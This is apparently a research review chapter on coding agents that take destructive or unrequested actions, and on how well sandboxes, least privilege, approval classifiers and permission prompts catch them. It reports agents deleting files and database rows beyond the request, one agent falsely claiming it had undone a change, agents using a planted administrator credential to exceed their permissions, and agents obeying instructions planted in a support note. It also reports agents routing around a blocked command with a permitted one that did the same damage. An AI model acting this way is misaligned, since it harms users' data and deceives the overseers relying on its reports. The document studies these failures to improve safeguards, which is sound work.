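Better wording helps only if someone knows what the command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes a standard command that takes its details from the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one project, the command deletes only build files, but in another, an error in the Makefile makes it delete the source code and the Git history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

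*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce Caper, a system that runs the command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a snapshot of the container where the agent works, turns off the network, and executes the command while recording what it does. It condenses the record into a short report of the files that changed, any passwords or keys the command read, and any attempts to connect to the network. A second model reads the report and the user's request, then allows or blocks the command. If the command is allowed, its changes stay. If it is blocked, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

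To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a tool that does no damage, so an approver that blocks the command in the twin has made a mistake.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
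| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the approver more of the conversation made it more suspicious but no better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Predicted effects had the same weakness, because they left the approver unsure. Only the observed effects reduced both kinds of error.

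Adding the conversation to the observed effects raised the harm rate from 1.0% to 7.8%. The cause may be the error that Anthropic found in its own classifier, which treated a user's request to run a tool as consent to everything the tool did. The difference is only about seven tasks, and the researchers ran each task once, so it could also be chance.

Caper also did better than auto mode inside Claude Code. Harm fell from 62.7% with auto mode to 6.9% with Caper on these tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these figures don't show how well Anthropic's own combination works. About 40% of the SABER tasks involve planted instructions rather than honest mistakes.

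The smaller improvement on SABER is probably the better guide. In the 102 tasks, the damage was plainly outside the request, so approvers only needed to see it. SABER includes more requests where the approver has to judge whether a visible effect is acceptable, and a report of effects isn't enough to decide that.

The outcome also depends on who reads the report and when. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its own changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. A separate approver that decided before the changes became permanent did much better with similar information.

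Caper's sandbox adds only about half a second to each command it allows, and the reports raise the average cost of a task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested only models as approvers, so it is not yet known whether such reports would help people as much, though Yan's work on plain descriptions suggests that they might.

This kind of check would probably have caught the Gemini CLI accident, because comparing the folder before and after the moves would have shown that all but one file had disappeared. It is less useful for preventing damage to other systems. Caper can't reverse anything that happens outside the container, so it keeps the network off during the trial run. If the agent tries to delete old branches from a shared server, the report can show that the command tried to contact the server, but not which branches would disappear or whether anyone still needs them.

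## Experiments that vary both the model and its safeguards

To compare better judgment with better guards directly, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Two research groups came close to this in 2026. One ran harmless coding tasks through several agent products, each with several models. The other let small models work on real databases with full or restricted permissions. The first comparison is imperfect because the products differ in much more than their guards, and the second because its models were far weaker than the leading ones.

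### How Overeager-Bench detects an overeager action

Qu and colleagues built Overeager-Bench from 500 harmless tasks. Each task comes with a sandboxed folder and a list of traps, fixed rules that each describe one action outside the user's request. They made about 7,500 runs with four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) and six models.

In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two project files, two junk files, and a file named .env.old with the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

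The test software records the agent's shell commands and its use of built-in file tools, and compares the folder before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if the agent springs at least one trap. No language model judges the runs, so others can use the recordings to recheck the verdicts. The researchers kept a task only if a scripted careless agent sprang more traps than a scripted careful one.

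Two people rechecked 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged as overeager. They agreed with 19 of the flags and found no overeager runs that the rules had missed. The published rates may therefore be somewhat too high, although the rules don't count damage that nobody listed as a trap.

### Differences between products and between models

Three of the models ran in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
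|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues class the first three products as acting freely, and these were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, which they class as asking before it continues, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, while the largest gap between models within one product was 15.9 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the product matters more than the model, and they attribute OpenHands' low rates to its gating.

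The explanation for OpenHands's low rates is doubtful, because the researchers had switched off interactive confirmation for the test, including in OpenHands, so no hard gate held its actions for approval. Its instructions and tools presumably made the difference. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the others, so its rates weren't low because it did less. The researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, but this can't explain the gap either, because the rate for GLM-4.6 would have been only 6.8% even if all 12 of its timed-out runs had been overeager.

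In a repeat of the test, OpenHands was overeager in 20% of runs on cleanup tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code and 9% for Codex CLI. Cleanup tasks are the closest to the old-branches example.

A policy of asking for confirmation can't explain the differences among the other products. Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager of the three models in Claude Code and the least overeager in Codex CLI, though both products ran without confirmation. Some other difference between the products changed its behavior, perhaps the system prompt or the way the tools work, but the experiment can't show which.

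The 27.7% figure is also less reliable than the others. The paper's appendix reports that 8.8% of those runs triggered a critical trap, which would be 44 of 500 runs, but it lists only 14 triggered critical traps in total. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the rate comes from at most about 160 runs. Without that combination of model and product, the largest gap between products for one model is 11.6 points and the largest gap between models in one product is about 8 points, so the product still matters more, but only slightly.

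### A follow-up that reversed the ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four products with five models each, over 10,000 runs. About 19.5% of the runs were overeager. The product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23%.

OpenHands went from best to worst, which weakens what otherwise looks like firm support for the first result. Its rates were now between 22.6% and 57.2%, while no other product exceeded 25.8% with any model. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%.

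The main reason is probably that the follow-up uses a broader detector, which also flags any run where the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, even if it triggers no trap. An agent that leaves a log file in the folder then counts the same as one that deletes the passwords. OpenHands may leave more working files behind, which many users would find untidy but acceptable.

The rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software steered runs toward the kinds of task that had triggered overeager behavior before and added pressure to the requests. It added a claim that a demo was five minutes away to some requests, and it added the line "Feel free to clean up anything else" to others. That line arguably authorizes some of the actions that the test counted as overeager.

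The 56% share depends heavily on OpenHands. The other three products average between 11.2% and 16.1%, while the models' averages within those products range from 5.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 20.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer choosing among those three products would therefore have gained more from choosing a careful model than from the choice of product.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate of any model in each of the four products, which suggests that careful judgment can carry over between products. But in the original test, its 13.8% rate in Codex CLI was the highest of the four models. The ranking of models seems to depend on the detector too, so neither test is a good basis for choosing a model.

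### Stating the allowed scope

A user can also reduce how much an agent must predict approval by writing down what it may do. Qu and colleagues tested this in Claude Code on 76 tasks, each in two otherwise identical versions, with and without a passage stating the allowed scope. Without the passage, GLM-4.6's overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 tasks), MiniMax-M2.7's from 3.9% to 21.1%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 3.9% to 15.8%.

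The effect was much smaller on the full set of 500 tasks. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs when the request said nothing about scope and in 11.8% when it named what was off limits, a difference that could easily be chance. Results on the small set also varied between runs, and in another run MiniMax-M2.7 reached only 6.6% without the passage. Stating the scope probably helps, but 17 points is closer to the maximum effect than to what a typical user should expect.

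A precise rule can work better than a general description. In Lim and Neo's read-only test, the written rule that stopped two of the three models also lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's general overeagerness score from 1.75 to 1.15 on a scale of 1 to 10. Kimi K3's score rose from 1.78 to 1.89. But even Kimi K3 sometimes responded to the rule. In one session it tried to change a file's permissions, then reread the rule and put its code in a different file.

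Other rules make no difference because the model already does what they require. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which an agent handles customers' requests. Researchers deleted the policy's instruction to get confirmation before making changes, and a DeepSeek model still asked before all 136 changes. A team that sees no effect may leave the rule out and later switch to a model that needs it.

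### Scripted mistakes with and without a backup

None of these tests measured whether anyone could recover what the agent destroyed. Kaya and colleagues included recovery in their experiment on database damage, which their paper introduces with a summary of the DataTalks.Club accident. They develop a database tool, but they did not include it among the safeguards they compared.

The first part of their study involved no model. A script made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting every row, or running a staging cleanup on production. It did so on four database systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers varied the permissions and the means of recovery:

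- Permissions: the script had full access, a least-privilege account that could change rows but not drop tables, a weak or strong filter that blocked commands that looked destructive, or the least-privilege account together with the strong filter.
- Recovery: the database had only what it keeps by default, or the minimum backup that its maker documents.

They marked every 50th row as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if any protected row was still missing or altered after an attempt to restore the data.

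With full access and no backup, 68 of the 80 applicable mistakes caused permanent loss, but none did with the documented backup. This shows that the makers' instructions work, but not how often backups work in practice, because the researchers had made the backup just before each mistake and nobody had added an order in the meantime. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

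Least privilege stopped every dropped table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. The strong filter stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates. This comparison overstates how well the filter works, because the same people wrote the filter and the list of mistakes in the same week. Neither safeguard stopped the staging cleanup that ran on production, because the account had permission to delete those rows and the command looked ordinary.

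### Small models at work on nine databases

In the second part, six small models carried out tasks on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. Typical tasks were to clean up staging, free disk space or repair a failing report. Each trial was a single session of at most 15 turns and took 26 seconds on average. The models had either full access or least privilege, with no backup beyond the system's defaults.

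With full access, permanent loss ranged from 0% of trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Among the four main models, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. The model therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the database.

Cassandra's result was zero because its automatic snapshots restored everything. The models still destroyed protected rows in 14% of the trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. This is the clearest case in either project of a guard making up for poor judgment. MySQL's result may look worse than it should, because the researchers had cleared the log of changes that MySQL keeps by default, which could have helped.

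With full access, 215 of the 392 losses affected only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of these, the user had told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the copy. The agent was following a careless instruction, so it is fairer to count only losses of original records.

| Database system | Trials with any permanent loss: full access → least privilege | Trials that lost original records: full access → least privilege |
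|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 57 → 1 | 48 → 0 |
| Kafka | 49 → 0 | 14 → 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| MySQL | 66 → 30 | 31 → 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 → 22 | 21 → 21 |
| OpenSearch | 47 → 16 | 14 → 13 |
| ClickHouse | 17 → 16 | 17 → 15 |
| Cassandra | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Each figure is out of 432 trials, except the one for ClickHouse with full access, which is out of 431. SQLite is missing because it has no user accounts to restrict.

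Least privilege worked where it blocked the commands that did the damage. On Valkey, commands that empty a whole database caused nearly all the record losses, and the restricted account could not run them. Part of that risk came from the test's layout, which put production data in the database where every new connection starts, so a command meant for staging could easily hit production.

On PostgreSQL, least privilege gave the original records no protection, because the account could still delete rows. When a model wasn't allowed to drop or empty a table to free disk space, it sometimes deleted the table's rows instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Forbidding one command gives little protection against an agent that keeps trying if another allowed command has the same result.

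Some of these losses resulted from prompt injection rather than overeagerness. In 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL trials with full access, the model was obeying an instruction that the researchers had planted in a support note.

The researchers had also planted an administrator credential, and agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. Agents saw the credential in only 106 trials, so they used it in almost a quarter of the trials where they had the chance. One model accounted for 20 of the 24 cases, and two of the cases ended in permanent loss. As in the PocketOS deletion, restricting an agent's account helps much less if the agent can also access a credential with broader permissions.

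### How much weight the database results can bear

Kaya and colleagues registered seven hypotheses before the experiment, and only three met their criteria. The first, that backups prevent permanent loss, was almost certain to hold because of the experiment's design. The second, that least privilege beats the filter, held for only one of nine kinds of mistake, changes to a table's structure, which the restricted account could not make by definition. The third, that attempted damage varies more between databases than between models, held on the original measure, which also counted deletions the user had asked for. There was no clear difference in a recount that excluded tasks where the user had asked for changes.

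The researchers added several of the most useful analyses after seeing the first results, including the count of original records, the restored Cassandra data and most of the credential cases. They label these additions clearly, and the findings make sense given what each account could do. But the findings should be tested again on new data before anyone relies on the exact figures.

The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 432 trials on each system repeat only 12 kinds of task with different wordings, models and random seeds, and the results hardly varied between repeats. When the researchers treated each kind of task as one observation, the effect of least privilege on original records was no longer statistically reliable for any single database.

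Another problem is that the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so they may have done less damage there than a more capable agent would. They still wiped whole databases on Valkey, because that takes one short command. Loss was no lower with a 35-billion-parameter model than with a 4-billion-parameter one, but both are too small to support firm conclusions about leading models.

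The study may also understate the benefit of good judgment, because the models had no way to ask the user a question and wait for the answer. A model that recognized an ambiguous request could only guess, stop, or report what it had found. The study used single short sessions, which leave out problems that develop over hours of work, such as an agent losing track of an early instruction.

### Whether the model or the safeguard made more difference

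The ranges for models and databases are not strictly comparable, because the widest gap among nine databases will tend to exceed the widest gap among four models even if both matter equally. For permanent loss, Kaya and colleagues estimate that the spread between databases was 1.13 times the spread between models, with a plausible range of 0.96 to 2.39, which doesn't settle whether the database or the model matters more.

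Guards and models also reduced the damage in different ways. Least privilege prevented almost all loss of original records on some systems and almost none on others, depending on whether it covered the command involved. Replacing the worst of the four main models with the best would have cut permanent loss by about 82%, but would still have left 30 losses in every 1,000 trials, while Cassandra's snapshots left none.

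The situation can matter more than the model or its safeguards. Lim and Neo found that each model's overeagerness score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its least and most troublesome situations. Within any one situation, the three models never differed by more than 0.43 points. An average over many tasks can therefore hide the few where a guard or better judgment is badly needed.

### Tests with newer models

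No one seems to have fully replicated either project with the leading models of late 2026. Three benchmarks from that year compare newer models across different harnesses, but they measure how often an attack succeeds, not how often an agent takes unapproved actions on a harmless task.

The experiments also disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the harness could change the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold. According to *V³AST-Bench* (2026), the harness matters more for stronger models than for weaker ones. One of its strong models, Qwen3.8-Max, was much safer in one harness than in another, although it handled harmless versions of the tasks about equally well in both. *ActBench* (2026), by contrast, found that changing the model moved the attack success rate by about 84 points, more than changing the harness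 did.

A fourth experiment used harmless tasks and recent models, but it measured the drawbacks of guards rather than what they prevent. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. They compared full access with two restricted settings, one without administrator rights and one under a strict policy that also limited the network and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them.

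Every model did worse under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and most of that drop came from removing administrator rights alone.

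Davidovich and colleagues also swapped two of the models between products. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, with no restrictions in either. The product evidently affects how well a model works even without guards, which is another reason not to attribute the differences in Overeager-Bench to an asking policy.

The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In two tasks examined more closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not install it. These workarounds stayed within limits that the operating system enforced, so their main effect was the extra cost. In the database study, agents also worked around a block, but they did so by replacing a forbidden command with a permitted one that destroyed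 the same rows.

The drop in task success was also fairly predictable. Success hardly changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strict policy, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. A team can therefore estimate much of the drop a guard will cause before deploying an agent, by checking which of the agent's usual procedures still work with the guard in place.

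## Observation: incident counts and records of everyday use

Experiments can show what changes an agent's behavior, but not how often agents do damage in ordinary work or whether people leave safeguards on. Evidence on those questions comes from collections of incident reports and the usage records of companies that sell agents. The usage records are more informative, mainly because they show what users do to safeguards that slow them down.

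### Failures that users reported on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas, whose study included the $2,400 cloud bill, searched the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which of the 16,586 issues described a safety failure and kept 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547.

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. A critical failure does immediate, irreversible harm, while a high-severity one takes a lot of manual work to repair. Data loss occurred in 170 cases. More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software.

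The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 221 cases. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without modifying any existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the model falsely reported that it had undone the change. Better approval prediction would have done little to help this developer, who had already said what was off limits. But the true share of such cases may be lower than 40%, because people who gave a clear instruction have more reason to complain when the agent ignores it.

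The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the issues, but this isn't the agents' failure rate, which can't be calculated because issue trackers don't record how many tasks the agents attempted. If the companies moved their ordinary bug reports to another site, the percentage would rise even if the agents behaved the same. Without task counts, the 65% figure also doesn't show that bug fixing and setup are especially dangerous, because developers may use agents for them more often.

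The severity ratings may also be too high, because this collection, like the case reports, probably overrepresents people without a working backup.

### Why more autonomy seems to cause more harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of the 92 (95%) harmed someone. People rarely publish near misses, so the 95% is not a reliable estimate of how often such failures do harm.

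Among registry records where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants, 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions, 24% of those involving semi-autonomous agents, and 54% of those involving fully autonomous ones. At first sight, this is strong evidence for keeping a person in control. The table breaks these figures down by how each case became public, and each cell gives the number of records with real harm out of the total.

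| How the case became public | Assistant | Person approves | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in ordinary use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
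| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve a victim, make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. The apparent effect of autonomy therefore comes largely from the mix of records. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Even these shares can't be used to compare the groups, because the figure for systems with human approval depends heavily on three records.

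The registry is even less useful for judging which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any safeguard performed. The other 97 would be misleading even with full information, because people rarely report it when a safeguard works.

Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate failure rates or compare safeguards. Their employer sells security products for agents, so they had a commercial reason to claim more.

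### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Even the basic facts in these reports need checking. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name. Two records, including the one on the Swedish television deletion, conflicted with their sources.

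Of the 72 incidents in their collection that caused real harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In the registry, the share is 87 of 184 (47%). Neither percentage describes agents in general. The two projects have different rules for what to include, and the registry also covers attacks on AI systems and accidents involving robots and vehicles.

Wang and colleagues also tested the reported causes. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the reported cause. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the production database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all 96 incidents, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

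The low rate in the controls is partly a result of their design, because the researchers had checked that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm there. The 18% to 33% rate is more informative because it shows that models released well after the Replit accident still make the same kind of mistake if the environment allows it.

All five models also did less harm when a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate fell to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm rates between 83% and 98%. This fits the case reports, where agents were often wrong about a fact rather than about what the user wanted. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a person who knows that the tests use the production database can usually give the tests a separate database instead.

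### How users answer prompts and turn them off

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they push back when there is something substantial to judge. The study of paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

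Users' settings are more revealing than their clicks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Standing permissions are also spreading. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a script can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but broad rules are common either way.

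Trębacz and colleagues found the same behavior among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of those who used Codex allowed every command that began with "python", and one person had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex without any restrictions.

People evidently turn off guards that interrupt them, so a guard gives less protection than its success rate while running suggests. Suppose a guard stops 90% of dangerous actions when it is on, but is off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, it stops only 67.5% of them. A weaker guard that stops 80% but never gives anyone a reason to turn it off would stop more. The first guard would stop even fewer if people turned it off for their longest and most ambitious tasks.

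Users who turn off approval prompts can also lose guards they didn't object to. Codex's Full Access mode removes the sandbox along with the prompts, so a developer who is only tired of approving actions also gives up the limits on files and network access. A separate development database or an automatic backup requires no approvals while the agent works, so approval fatigue isn't a reason to turn it off. People may still do so to save money or get a tool working.

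### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

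Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, although people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

Watching an agent is also a weak defense against sudden damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and few users could have noticed and stopped it in time. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

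Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This suggests the model has some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic cautions it may not be stopping at the right moments. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with a penalty for unnecessary questions.

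The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Even at that low rate, an agent that makes 200 calls would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Many of those are presumably wanted, such as sending an email at the user's request.

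These figures are rough because Claude estimated them from limited context. The context didn't show whether a person reviewed the work later, and Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. The study also doesn't compare damage with and without safeguards.

### How far sandboxes and classifiers reduce interruptions

Anthropic gave approval fatigue as one reason for introducing Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. In internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session that would have shown 60 prompts shows about 10, few enough that the user may still read them.

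The remaining prompts also deserve more attention. If one prompt in 1,000 was dangerous before, and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, about one in 160 is dangerous afterwards. But Anthropic's engineers may have configured their sandboxes better than most customers would, and the 84% drop in prompts measures convenience, not how much damage the sandbox prevented.

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, adding a classifier gate to the sandbox cut interruptions from 720 to three. OpenAI estimates the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold, although the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox settings.

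Cursor has published similar figures. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Some large customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, a rate that gives engineers a strong reason to look for a way around the guard.

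Some of Anthropic's customers describe the same pressure. At Gusto, a business software company, permission prompts had been pushing engineers toward turning the checks off entirely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts now include a block by auto mode. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic reported in March, most blocks could be false alarms.

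These customers don't rely on the classifier alone. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands outright. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic chose these companies for a promotional article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence, but their precautions are informative.

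### Serious harm under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic has also compared the harm that occurred in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database.

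Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the most direct comparison available from ordinary use, but because of how the sessions were selected and graded, the difference could have other explanations.

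The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions may well get flagged more often for harmless reasons, since they are longer and contain more actions that could look suspicious. The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, because a longer session gives the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions in either group.

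Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If other users follow this advice as Kunsman does, the work most likely to cause production-level harm is done under manual approval. That would raise the figure for manual approval even if people reviewed every command well.

The grading may favor auto mode too. The grading model had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for an action, and Anthropic's classifier sometimes gets the same judgment wrong by treating a loose remark as consent. If the grading model makes that mistake, it will label a harmful action as one the user requested, and the action won't be counted. People would need to check a sample of the grades to rule this out.

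The result agrees with the tester study, where auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people usually practice it, though probably not by the factor of 2.6 that the session figures imply. The article gives no such figure for bypass mode, which many users would choose if they didn't use auto mode.

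### How practitioners decide what to allow

Usage records don't show why people approve a request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could usually select more than one statement.

| Statement | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
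| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writing, deletion and requests for higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| I am more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| I would never allow deletion | 23.4% |
| I would never grant administrator access | 56.1% |

These answers probably make people look more careful than they are. Respondents described their own behavior, and many joined through professional contacts or online groups about agents. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees admitted that they understood only partly or not at all.

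Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. A guard can therefore weaken the user's judgment as well as the model's. If the isolation fails, the danger is the same as in the AI laboratories' test systems.

About 67% of practitioners were also less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Permissions can't fully specify which actions fit a task, and two interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The other gave an agent full permission and found that it created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

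Refusals can be just as ambiguous. An interviewee who was debugging with Codex denied several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A user who denies access to a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any solution that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean.

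They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since some participants clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or had a deadline. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a system that predicts a user's next decision from past ones. If such a system learned from ordinary approval logs, it could predict the user's clicks accurately and still misjudge what the user wanted. At a 97% approval rate, a program that approved everything would match 97% of the decisions in the log, including any deletion the user approved without reading.
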